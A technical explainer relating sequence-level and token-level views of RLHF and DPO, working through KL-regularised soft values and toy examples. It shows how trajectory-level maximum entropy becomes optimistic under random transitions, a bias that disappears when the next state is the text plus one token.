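# Sequence-level and token-level preference learning for language models, and the role of deterministic transitions

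## What does it mean to learn preferences over whole responses or over single tokens?

Preference learning trains a language model from comparisons. People read two or more responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and training then makes text of the preferred kind more probable. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a scoring model to the comparisons and then train the language model to write text that scores well. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method from early work on control problems to ChatGPT, which made it famous. RLHF is now one of several techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training on web text.

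A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. We can describe its answer to a question as a single decision about which response to give, or as a sequence of decisions, one per token. People usually judge the finished response, but the model assigns probabilities to individual tokens, so training it on preferences requires a way to relate judgements of whole responses to token probabilities.

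### The policy, the reference model and a small example

The text that the user supplies is the prompt, x. The text that comes back is the response, y, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The prefix at any moment is the prompt together with the response tokens produced so far. Given a prefix s, the model assigns a probability to every token u in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special end token or runs into a length limit. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a rule, which turns a situation into probabilities of actions, a policy, and write it π(u|s). The probability of a whole response is then a product over its tokens:

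π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Preference training normally starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on written demonstrations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. They keep a frozen copy of this model, called the reference model π_ref, and penalise the policy during training for departing from it.

The quantities below are easy to check by hand in a toy case with one prompt, the vocabulary {a, b}, and responses of exactly two tokens, so no end token is needed. The reference model assigns probability 0.5 to each token at the start and again after a. After b, the probabilities are 0.9 for a and 0.1 for b. The last column lists the rewards. All logarithms are natural.

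| Response | Reference probability of first token | Reference probability of second token | Reference probability of response | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| ab | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| ba | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| bb | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | ln 16 ≈ 2.77 |

The best response is also the rarest, because after its first token the reference model nearly always picks a token that has zero reward.

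### One action or many

On the sequence-level view, answering a prompt is a contextual bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler pulls one arm and receives one payout, which ends the episode. "Contextual" means that the gambler sees some information before choosing. Here the prompt is the context, the whole response is the arm, and the payout is a single reward r(x, y). The toy case has four arms, while a real model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of length 100. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this formulation has no states or transitions.

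The token-level view treats the same text as a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice. It has states, actions, a transition rule for moving between states, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) define these parts for a language model. A state is a prefix, and an action is a token from the vocabulary. The transition appends the token to the prefix, so choosing u in state s leads to su. Episodes start at a prompt and stop at the end token, which leads to a terminal state with no further reward. In the toy case, the process starts at the prompt, moves to a or b, and stops at aa, ab, ba or bb.

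Generating a token appends it to the existing text, so the transition to the next state is deterministic. All the randomness in a response comes from sampling tokens from the policy. In most decision problems, chance also affects the result of an action, as when a robot's wheel slips. The states in text generation form a tree, because each prefix contains its entire history and two different token sequences can never lead to the same state.

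In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) present the two formulations as views of the same learning problem. They differ in whether a decision is a whole response or a single token, and therefore in where a reward can be assigned. Neither is a claim about what happens inside the network.

### From comparisons to rewards

Nobody hands the developer a reward function. The usual way of getting one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, under which the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ depends on the difference in their rewards:

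P(y preferred to y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

In the toy case, a judge who follows this rule picks ab over aa with probability 2/3 and bb over ab with probability 8/9, and is indifferent between aa and ba. Developers learn the reward by choosing the function that makes the comparisons they collected most probable. The predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt doesn't change them.

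This is a convenient assumption about people, and Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well. It allows for disagreement, which is common. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

A second form of the model gives each step its own reward and compares the totals:

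P(y preferred to y′) = σ( Σₜ r(sₜ, yₜ) − Σₜ r(s′ₜ, y′ₜ) )

Here sₜ is the prefix before token yₜ. This form is the older one in deep reinforcement learning. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) had people choose between two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and modelled each choice using the sum of predicted rewards over the steps of each clip. It likened this model to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. *DPO Meets PPO*, by Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), uses the same formula for language models, with tokens in place of video steps.

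Token rewards and response rewards can express exactly the same preferences over complete responses. Summing the token rewards gives a response reward r(x, y), and a response reward can be converted to token rewards by assigning all of it to the last token and zero to the others. The token form adds only a division of the total among tokens, which comparisons of complete responses cannot determine. In the toy case, suppose an opening b earns 0, and the second token earns 0 if it is a and ln 16 if it is b. Alternatively, suppose the opening b earns ln 4, and the second token earns −ln 4 if it is a and ln 4 if it is b. Both assignments give totals of 0 for ba and ln 16 for bb, so no number of comparisons between whole responses could distinguish them.

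That freedom can be useful. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that in control problems, the summed form lets the fitting procedure spread reward over the steps in whatever way best fits the data. State–action pairs that appear often in preferred trajectories then tend to receive high rewards, which can make the reward function easier to learn from. A reward model that outputs one number per response cannot directly spread reward over steps.

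### The KL-regularised objective

A learned reward is only a fit to limited data, and a policy trained to maximise it without restraint tends to find text that scores well and reads badly. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference model. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on text that the reference model rarely writes. The KL-regularised objective is to choose the policy that maximises

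E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

where the first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses and β > 0 sets the price of departure. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied this recipe to language models early on, with a reward learned from people who picked the best of four continuations. The researchers either held β constant or adjusted it during training to reach a chosen divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents a collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

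In the toy case with β = 1, a policy that always writes bb earns the top reward of 2.77. But the reference model writes bb with probability only 0.05, so the divergence is ln 20, or about 3.00, and the net score is about −0.22. The reference model itself has no penalty and averages a reward of about 0.31, so it scores higher. The best policy must lie somewhere between these two.

The penalty can also be split across tokens, because the probability of a response is a product of token probabilities and its log ratio is therefore a sum. For the policy that always writes bb, raising the probability of the first b from 0.5 to 1 adds ln 2 to the penalty, and raising that of the second from 0.1 to 1 adds ln 10, for a total of ln 20. Brown and colleagues state the general identity that the divergence between two distributions over responses equals the expected sum of the divergences between their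 next-token distributions at each token. One can therefore write the objective with a single penalty at the end of the response or with a penalty at each token.

Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as developers have turned to training reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, and that many such implementations switch the penalty off. The formulas below require the penalty, with β above zero.

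### Soft value, soft Q and soft advantage

The sequence-level view needs no measure of how good an unfinished response is, because it has no unfinished responses. The token-level view does need one. The soft value of a prefix, V(s), is the most that any policy can expect to earn from that point on, counting future rewards and subtracting future KL penalties. The soft Q of a prefix and a next token, Q(s, u), is the most that any policy can expect once u has come next, before any charge for having chosen u. The soft advantage, A(s, u), is the difference between them, and measures how much better or worse the position looks once the choice of u is settled. As formulas, with V equal to zero for a finished response:

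Q(s, u) = r(s, u) + V(su)

V(s) = β log Σᵤ π_ref(u|s) · exp( Q(s, u) / β )

A(s, u) = Q(s, u) − V(s)

One computes the soft values and soft Qs backwards, starting with the last tokens because nothing follows them. Each soft value is then used to compute the soft Q of the token before it. The definitions follow *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017), which covers general environments and therefore averages over the possible next states. With text, the only next state is su, so the average drops out of the first line.

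The odd-looking second line has a short explanation. At a given prefix the policy must choose next-token probabilities that make the average of Q as large as possible, less β times the divergence from the reference model at that prefix. Schulman and colleagues show that, for any choice of π, this quantity equals

V(s) − β · KL( π(·|s) ‖ π_opt(·|s) ), where π_opt(u|s) = π_ref(u|s) · exp( A(s, u) / β )

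The policy does not affect the first term. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π_opt. So V(s) is the best attainable score, and π_opt attains it. The soft advantage therefore determines the probability of each token under the optimal policy. A token with an advantage of zero keeps its reference probability, and one with an advantage of β ln 2 is twice as likely as under the reference policy.

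"Soft" means that V(s) is a smoothed maximum of the Q values of the available tokens. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a state is a hard maximum, the Q of its best action. As β shrinks towards zero, V(s) approaches the highest Q among the tokens the reference model can produce, and as β grows, it approaches the average Q under the reference model.

Papers define Q differently. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) and Zhong and colleagues both include the term β log π_ref(u|s) in Q, so their optimal policy is exp((Q − V)/β), with no reference-model factor in front. This choice changes Q and Q − V, but it does not change V or the policy.

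### A reward for responses, an optimiser for tokens

Standard RLHF uses both views. The InstructGPT team asked labellers to rank between four and nine complete responses to a prompt, then fitted a reward model that gives each response one number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes this as "a bandit environment", where the model responds to a prompt, receives a reward and the episode ends. But the team trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm for problems with many steps. The team used a value function, which estimates future reward from a given state, and applied the KL penalty at every token.

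To use a whole-response reward in token-level training, PPO implementations put the entire learned reward on the last token. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes each generated token as an action and each partial sequence as a state. Only the end token receives the reward model's score, and every other token receives only its share of the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues call this "an interesting contradiction", because the reward belongs to a bandit problem while the value function and the optimisation work per token.

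Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, has no such mixture. It fits the policy to the comparisons with a single classification loss, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. It starts from the same KL-regularised objective and the one-reward form of the Bradley–Terry model, and the original derivation treats the whole response as a single action. Unlike the other popular method, it therefore had no explicit account of individual tokens.

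Researchers drew opposite conclusions from the mismatch. Zhong and colleagues suspect that it is one reason why open-source PPO performs below its potential, and they propose giving the algorithm the token-level rewards it was designed for. *Back to Basics*, as they summarise it, argues instead that a single reward at the end and deterministic transitions make PPO a poor fit for RLHF, and that simpler algorithms in the style of REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method, do better. Kaufmann and colleagues likewise see deterministic transitions as the main appeal of the bandit formulation, because they leave no unknown dynamics to explore and so allow simpler methods such as DPO.

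## Why does maximum entropy over whole trajectories make an agent optimistic in a random world?

The soft Q in the previous section doesn't average over next states, because in text generation each token leads to only one next state. When the next state is random, as when a model waits for a tool's reply, an average is needed, and researchers have added it to the soft Q in two ways. One version averages the values of the possible next states. The other averages the exponentials of those values and then takes the logarithm, and a policy built on it acts as though good outcomes were more likely than they are.

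### Two principles from the study of imitation

Both versions began in inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from demonstrations of a task. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to infer taxi drivers' preferences from their routes. They described each route by features, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and modeled the reward as a weighted sum of these features. They then looked for a distribution over routes whose average features match those of the drivers' routes.

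Many distributions pass that test. Under the principle of maximum entropy, we choose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would include a preference that the data do not support. Entropy measures uncertainty as the average of −log p over the outcomes, so it is zero when one outcome is certain and ln n when n outcomes are equally likely.

On a road map, where a turn always leads to the same street, maximum entropy over trajectories makes the probability of a trajectory τ, the whole sequence of states and actions, proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Routes with equal rewards are therefore equally likely, wherever they branch. The 2008 paper contrasts this with a model that chooses each action by the reward of the best route beyond it. If one of three equally good routes splits off at the start and the other two share their first stretch, the action-by-action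 model gives the lone route a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each.

Random transitions complicate matters. Ziebart and colleagues imagined drawing the outcome of every possible action in advance, which makes the problem deterministic, then applying their formula and averaging over the draws. That average is generally intractable. They therefore assumed that the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour and that the normalising constant is the same for every draw. This gave them

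p(τ) = (1/Z) · p(s₁) · ∏ₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · exp( Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) )

In this trajectory-level maximum entropy model, the transition probabilities describe the dynamics, and the exponential reweights each trajectory by its reward. The model was proposed as an approximation for worlds with little randomness, and it was tested on the roads around Pittsburgh, represented as a deterministic process with more than 300,000 states. Its most likely routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes drivers took, compared with 77.7% for the best competing model. Because the test was deterministic, this result is no evidence about how the formula behaves when transitions are random.

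Two years later, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, proposed a replacement. Someone acting in an uncertain world sees each state only after choosing the action that led to it, so a later state cannot influence an earlier choice. The entropy of the actions given the full list of states ignores this order. Causal entropy respects it by measuring the uncertainty of each action given only the past:

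H(A‖S) = Σₜ H( Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁ )

Maximum causal entropy maximises this quantity under the same feature-matching constraint, without changing the transition probabilities. The 2010 paper proves that the resulting policy minimises the worst-case prediction loss when states appear one at a time, and notes that the 2008 treatment of random environments lacks this guarantee. Its helicopter-control experiment compared the new method with maximum margin planning, a different imitation method, and did not test the 2008 model, so the case against that model is purely mathematical.

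### Two backups

Both models produce a soft value and a soft Q. The formulas of the previous section apply with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, because a policy's entropy is a constant minus its KL divergence from the uniform policy. The constant shifts the values but does not affect the choice of action.

To find the trajectory-level policy, we add up the weights of all the ways in which a trajectory can continue. Let Z(s, a) be the total weight of the continuations once the agent has taken action a in state s, and let Z(s) be the sum of Z(s, a) over the actions. Each continuation consists of the immediate reward, a chance move to some next state s′, and whatever follows s′. So

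Z(s, a) = exp( r(s, a) ) · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · Z(s′)

and the model picks a with probability Z(s, a) / Z(s). Now write Q(s, a) for log Z(s, a) and V(s) for log Z(s). Taking logarithms gives the trajectory-level backup, the rule that carries values from later states to earlier ones:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[ exp( V(s′) ) ]

The algorithm in the 2008 paper runs this recursion in terms of Z. For maximum causal entropy, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey derived the causal backup:

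Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ]

In both cases E averages over the true probabilities of the next state, V(s) is log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)), and the policy is exp(Q − V). The two models therefore treat the agent's choices the same way and differ only in how they treat chance. The trajectory-level model takes a soft maximum over outcomes, as if they were also actions. If we replace the soft maximum over actions with a hard one, the causal backup becomes ordinary value iteration, the textbook method of optimal planning.

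The logarithm of the average exponential of the next states' values is never below the plain average of those values. The two are equal only when all the possible next states have the same value, which is always the case when there is just one, as in text generation. When an action's possible next states differ in value, the trajectory-level backup overestimates that action's value.

### Buying luck at a logarithmic price

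Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains where the excess comes from. He adds to every step an imaginary yes-or-no observation, "this step was optimal", which is yes with probability exp(r), where r is the step's reward. (Rewards must then be zero or negative, which can be ensured by subtracting the largest reward from all of them.) Conditioning on a yes at every step produces exactly the trajectory-level distribution, so the model describes what probably happened, given that everything went well.

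If we hear that a gambler went home rich, we should raise our estimate that the gambler bet heavily, and also our estimate that the wheel was kind. Conditioning on success does both here too. It replaces the true transition probabilities with

p*(s′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · exp( V(s′) ) / E[ exp(V) ]

which favour the outcomes that lead to high reward. The policy that comes out of this calculation suits a world that follows p*, but the agent has to use it in a world that follows p.

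A standard identity expresses the same thing as a purchase:

log E[ exp( V(s′) ) ] = max over q of { E_q[ V(s′) ] − KL( q ‖ p ) }

On the right-hand side, the agent picks its own distribution q over the outcomes and receives the average value under q minus the KL divergence between q and the true distribution. The best choice of q is p*. This is what Levine means by an agent that is allowed to control the dynamics but is penalized for deviating from the true ones.

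The penalty for assuming a favorable outcome is small. Treating an outcome of probability ε as certain incurs a penalty of log(1/ε), which is 2.3 for a one-in-ten chance and 13.8 for one in a million. Rewards can easily exceed that. Ruling out a disaster of probability ε incurs an even smaller penalty, −log(1 − ε), however large the disaster. Suppose an action gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01, and the alternative gives 0. The trajectory-level policy takes the action with probability 0.73, because it can ignore the catastrophe for a penalty of 0.01. The causal policy must include the catastrophe in its expected reward, so it takes the action with a probability of only about 1 in 8,000.

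### A gamble worked through

A single decision with a rare prize shows the size of the effect. The safe action pays 0. The risky action pays +5 with probability 0.1 and −5 with probability 0.9, so on average it loses 4. The trajectory-level backup gives

Q(risky) = log( 0.1 · e⁵ + 0.9 · e⁻⁵ ) ≈ log 14.85 ≈ 2.70

The safe action has a Q of 0 and so a weight of 1. The policy therefore takes the risky action with probability 14.85 / 15.85, or 0.937. Under the model, the lucky outcome then has probability 0.1 · e⁵ / 14.85, or 99.96%. The risky action's value of 2.70 is an imagined reward of almost exactly 5 minus a penalty of 2.30 for raising a 10% chance to near certainty.

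For the causal policy, Q(risky) is the plain average, −4, so the policy takes the risk with probability e⁻⁴ / (1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.018. This probability isn't zero because the entropy term keeps the probability of every action above zero.

The trajectory-level model also overestimates the average reward. It predicts 4.68, but an agent that took the gamble 93.7% of the time in the real world would average −3.75.

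The shortcut in the 2008 derivation causes most of this optimism. Without it, we would draw the outcome of the gamble first and normalise separately for each draw. The risky action would then have an overall probability of about 0.105, nearly 1 if the draw is lucky and nearly 0 if it is not. The agent would still act as if it had seen the card before betting, but the lucky draw would keep its true probability of 0.1. The normalising constants are about 149 for the lucky draw and 1.007 for the unlucky one. The shortcut treats them as equal, which gives the winning trajectory most of the probability.

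The difference between the two policies also depends on the stakes. If we shrink the payoffs to +0.5 and −0.5, the trajectory-level policy takes the risk with probability 0.415 and the causal policy with probability 0.401, so the assumption that randomness has a limited effect is harmless. If we raise the payoffs to +50 and −50, the trajectory-level policy gambles almost every time and the causal policy almost never. Lowering β has the same effect as raising the stakes, since the formulas divide the rewards by β. As the entropy term weakens, the causal policy approaches one that maximises expected reward, while the trajectory-level policy approaches one that plans for the best possible outcome, however unlikely.

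*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) illustrates the bias with a small environment called RiskyPath, simplified from an example in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010). An agent can reach its goal for certain in two steps, or try a shortcut that reaches the goal in one step half the time and otherwise ends in a bad state. The goal is worth 1 and the bad state −100. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards with each step of delay, so reaching the goal by the shortcut is worth more.

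The trajectory-level model assumes that the agent can reach the goal by the shortcut with as high a probability as it likes, for a penalty of ln 2. Gleave and Toyer conclude that it would favour the shortcut whenever γ is small enough. If the agent collects each reward once, on the step that enters the state, the shortcut has weight e/2 and the safe path has weight e^γ, so the shortcut has the larger weight when γ is below 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31. The shortcut's true expected reward is −49.5, while the safe path's is never negative. The threshold would be the same if the −100 reward were −1,000,000.

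### Freezing the dynamics

Levine's repair takes away the power to buy luck. We still look for a distribution close to the trajectory-level one, but we search only among distributions that a real agent could bring about. These all have the form

q(τ) = p(s₁) · ∏ₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · π(aₜ | sₜ)

with the true transition probabilities and a free choice of policy. Approximating a distribution by the nearest member of a restricted family is called structured variational inference, and the measure of nearness is the KL divergence of q from p. The transition probabilities appear in both distributions, so they cancel from the log ratio. Minimising the divergence then amounts to maximising

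E[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) ]

which is expected reward plus the entropy of the actions.

As in the previous section, we solve this backwards, and V(s) is the most the agent can earn from state s. At each step before the last, the action affects the future only through the state it leads to, and that state is drawn from the true transition probabilities. The agent can therefore count only on the average of V(s′), so E[V(s′)] replaces log E[exp(V(s′))] in the formula for Q, which gives the causal backup.

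The fix does not require knowing the transition probabilities. *Latent Space Policies for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Hartikainen and colleagues, 2018) uses the same constraint to train simulated robots, and points out that an algorithm can sample transitions from the environment. Bad outcomes occur in those samples at their true rate.

### Seeking noise for its own sake

A second fault appears when someone keeps the true dynamics but rewards the entropy of the whole trajectory. Gleave and Toyer split that entropy into two parts, which without discounting are

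H(S, A) = Σₜ H( Sₜ | Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁ ) + Σₜ H( Aₜ | Sₜ )

The first sum is the transition entropy, which measures how unpredictably the world responds. The second is the causal entropy of the actions. An agent that gets a bonus for the total can earn it by going where outcomes are hardest to predict, even if those outcomes are never good. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, call the unwanted part a "bonus entropy" and say that maximum causal entropy removes it.

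This fault and optimism can each occur without the other, but they are easy to confuse because both draw an agent towards randomness and the causal objective corrects both. For example, an agent might choose between a door that leads to one room and a door that leads to one of 1,000 rooms with equal probability, where every room is worth 0. Optimism can't affect this choice, because no outcome is better than any other.

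| Objective | Probability of taking the gamble | Probability of choosing the door to 1,000 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-level maximum entropy, with dynamics factors | 0.937 | 0.5 |
| Reward plus entropy of the whole trajectory, true dynamics | 0.025 | 0.999 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 0.018 | 0.5 |

The trajectory-level model gives the doors equal probability. Each of the 1,000 rooms carries a factor of 1/1,000, so their weights add up to 1, the same as for the single room. With the true dynamics and a bonus for total entropy, the unpredictable door gets an extra ln 1,000, or 6.9, and the agent nearly always takes it. That agent is not optimistic about the gamble, though, because a 10–90 outcome has an entropy of only 0.33, which hardly offsets an average loss of 4.

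The optimism bias, the fault in the first row of the table, comes from reweighting chance events by their rewards. Noise that does not affect reward does not cause it.

### Is likelihood the wrong objective?

If conditioning on success gives bad advice in a random world, control may have little to do with inference, a doubt Eysenbach and Levine (2019) raise in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*. Given a policy, the likelihood that every step counts as optimal is the average of exp(Σₜ r) over its trajectories. The logarithm of that average is roughly the mean total reward plus half its variance. (Their formula has the whole variance, which doesn't affect the argument.) Maximising this likelihood therefore favours policies whose total reward varies more.

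The gamble has a mean of −4 and a variance of 9, so this estimate is 0.5, which is better than the safe action's 0. The exact figure is 2.70, so a policy that maximised likelihood would gamble every time. Eysenbach and Levine grant that maximising a lower bound on the likelihood, as Levine's tutorial does, can avoid this. But they think the need for such an artificial constraint suggests that likelihood is "not what we actually want to maximize".

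They are right about likelihood, but the bound is still the better objective for planning. Variational methods usually settle for a bound because the exact calculation takes too much computation, and the gap between the two is then an error. Here the exact calculation may be feasible, but it is the wrong one for choosing actions. The gap comes from holding the dynamics fixed, and that constraint is correct because the agent chooses its actions but not what the world does next. In the gamble, the soft value of the starting state is 2.76 under the trajectory-level model and 0.02 with the dynamics fixed. The difference of 2.74 is the soft value the agent would gain if it could change the odds. No real agent can do that, so a tighter bound would lead to a worse plan.

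Eysenbach and Levine accept the policy that the bound produces but justify it on other grounds. They show that reward plus action entropy is the right objective for certain problems in which the reward is uncertain. One is a game against an adversary who chooses the reward function, where a predictable agent is easy to exploit. The disagreement is over why one should use the causal objective, and it does not change the causal backup.

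Later work supports treating planning as a separate kind of inference. Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, show that common types of probabilistic inference differ in how they weight the entropy terms of a single variational problem, and that planning has its own set of weights. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, describe the resulting entropy term as the full trajectory entropy minus the entropy of the actions. If the transitions stay at their true probabilities, the remaining transition entropy cancels the logarithms of the dynamics factors, leaving only expected reward.

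The weights alone do not remove the optimism. If the optimiser can also change the transition probabilities, the same terms become the KL penalty in the purchase identity, and the agent can again plan as if lucky transitions were more likely than they are. The transition probabilities must still be held fixed wherever chance can change the outcome. Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku find that the types of inference earlier researchers used for planning are adequate only in environments with little randomness.

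## Why does the optimism vanish when the next state is the text plus one token?

In text generation, choosing the token u always turns the prefix s into su, so the result of each choice doesn't depend on luck. Holding the transition probabilities fixed therefore makes no difference, and the trajectory-level and causal models produce the same policy. We can write that policy either as one formula for whole responses or as a rule for choosing each token.

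### With one possible next state, the backups agree

The two backups of the previous section differ only in how they average over next states. If su is the only next state, the average has a single term, with probability 1, and

log E[ exp( V(s′) ) ] = log( exp( V(su) ) ) = V(su) = E[ V(s′) ]

Both models give a finished response a soft value of zero, so they assign the same Q to the last token of any response. They use the same formula to get V from Q, so they also assign the same soft value to the prefix before that token. The same argument applies to each earlier token in turn, so the two models match at every prefix.

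The agent also can't accept a finite KL penalty in exchange for assuming luckier transitions, because any distribution over next states that gives some probability to a state other than su has an infinite KL divergence from the true one. Levine makes the equivalent point in a footnote, that conditioning on success can't change the transition probabilities when only one transition is possible.

The attraction to noise also disappears because the transition entropy is zero. A bonus for the entropy of the whole trajectory then equals a bonus for the entropy of the actions. Gleave and Toyer conclude from this that the two kinds of entropy maximisation are equivalent in deterministic environments.

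### Multiplying the token probabilities

To get from tokens to responses, we start with the optimal policy and write out its soft advantage:

π_opt(u|s) = π_ref(u|s) · exp( ( r(s, u) + V(su) − V(s) ) / β )

The probability of a response is the product of these factors over its tokens, so the exponents add up. The soft value of each intermediate prefix appears twice in the sum, with a plus sign for the token that leads to the prefix and a minus sign for the token that follows it. These terms cancel, as the sections of a telescope slide into one another. Only the soft value of the finished response, which is zero, and that of the prompt remain:

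π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x), where β log Z(x) = V(x)

The probabilities of all responses must sum to 1, so Z(x) is also the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses. Gleave and Toyer prove the version without a reference model. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, the causal policy gives every feasible trajectory the probability exp(total reward)/Z, where log Z is the soft value of the starting state. This is the trajectory-level formula with every dynamics factor equal to 1.

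Repeating the multiplication with random transitions shows what determinism contributes. The causal policy's exponent then contains the average E[V(s′)], while the next factor subtracts the soft value of the state that actually occurred. With β = 1, every chance event leaves behind a factor of

exp( E[ V(s′) ] − V(s′) )

which is below 1 when the outcome is better than average and above 1 when it is worse. In the gamble of the previous section, it is e⁻⁹ for the win and e for the loss. The trajectory-level model leaves these factors out, and its optimism comes from that omission. In text generation every one of them equals 1.

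### The reference model as a base measure

In the formula for whole responses, the reference probabilities are a base measure, meaning starting weights that are multiplied by the exponentials of the rewards. Levine notes that a non-uniform prior over actions can be absorbed into the reward. For text, this means adding β log π_ref(u|s) to each token's reward and maximising reward plus β times entropy. A response that the reference model cannot produce has a starting weight of zero, so no finite reward can make it possible.

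When all trajectories have the same number of steps, a uniform reference policy gives the same result as having no reference model. But responses vary in length, and entropy by itself counts every finished response equally. With 100,000 ordinary tokens, each extra token of length multiplies the number of possible responses by 100,000. If every reward were zero, an agent that maximised entropy would therefore nearly always write to the length limit. With a reference model as the base measure, the same agent would copy that model.

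The base measure also helps with an objection from the study of route choice. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in the deterministic model the ratio between the probabilities of two trajectories depends only on their rewards. The three equally good routes of the previous section are therefore equally likely. Mai and colleagues object that two routes that are almost the same road should count as roughly one. Text has the same problem with near-identical wordings of one answer. Under the KL-regularised objective, however, the ratio also depends on the reference probabilities. If the reference model divides an answer's probability among its wordings, having many wordings doesn't multiply the answer's total weight.

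The formula has the form of Bayes' rule. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as a prior, the reward as evidence and the optimal policy as the posterior, which training approximates. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) makes the connection explicit by identifying the KL-regularised objective with a lower bound on the log-likelihood that the text is optimal.

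When transitions are random, this bound and the likelihood itself lead to different policies, and the bound is the better objective. For text, they lead to the same policy, which attains the bound exactly, with a score of β log Z(x), because there are no random dynamics to hold fixed. Korbak and Perez suggest that reinforcement learning is therefore a poor framework for thinking about fine-tuning. This agreement supports their description of the target distribution, but it doesn't show that either framework is better, since the same distribution is also the exact solution of a Markov decision process.

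There is a practical use for the inference view at the level of tokens. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) defines the soft Q of a partial response through an average over the reference model's possible completions, without a step-by-step recursion. If all the reward comes at the end, the soft value of a prefix is

V(s) = β log E[ exp( r(x, y) / β ) ]

where the average is over responses that the reference model writes from s onward. In principle we can estimate it by sampling completions and scoring them. The estimate is unreliable when a rare completion has a very high reward, because a modest sample will probably miss it.

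### The toy case, solved both ways

We can check this by hand with the two-token example from the beginning, where β = 1. In the sequence-level view, we multiply each sequence's reference probability by the exponential of its reward, then divide by the sum of these products, Z = 2.

| Response | Reference probability | Exponential of reward | Weight | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
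| ab | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| ba | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| bb | 0.05 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The token-level calculation starts with the second token. After an opening a, the reference model picks each token with probability 0.5, so the soft value is ln(0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 2) = ln 1.5. After an opening b, it is ln(0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 16) = ln 2.5. The first token has no reward of its own, so its soft Q is the soft value of the prefix it creates. The soft value at the start is therefore ln(0.5 · 1.5 + 0.5 · 2.5) = ln 2, which matches Z = 2.

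| Prefix | Soft value | Probability that a comes next | Probability that b comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Prompt and a | ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Prompt and b | ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Multiplying the token probabilities along each path reproduces the probabilities in the first table. For example, bb has probability 0.625 · 0.64 = 0.40 and ba has 0.625 · 0.36 = 0.225. The policy's net score is 0.69, compared with 0.31 for the reference model and −0.22 for a policy that always writes bb.

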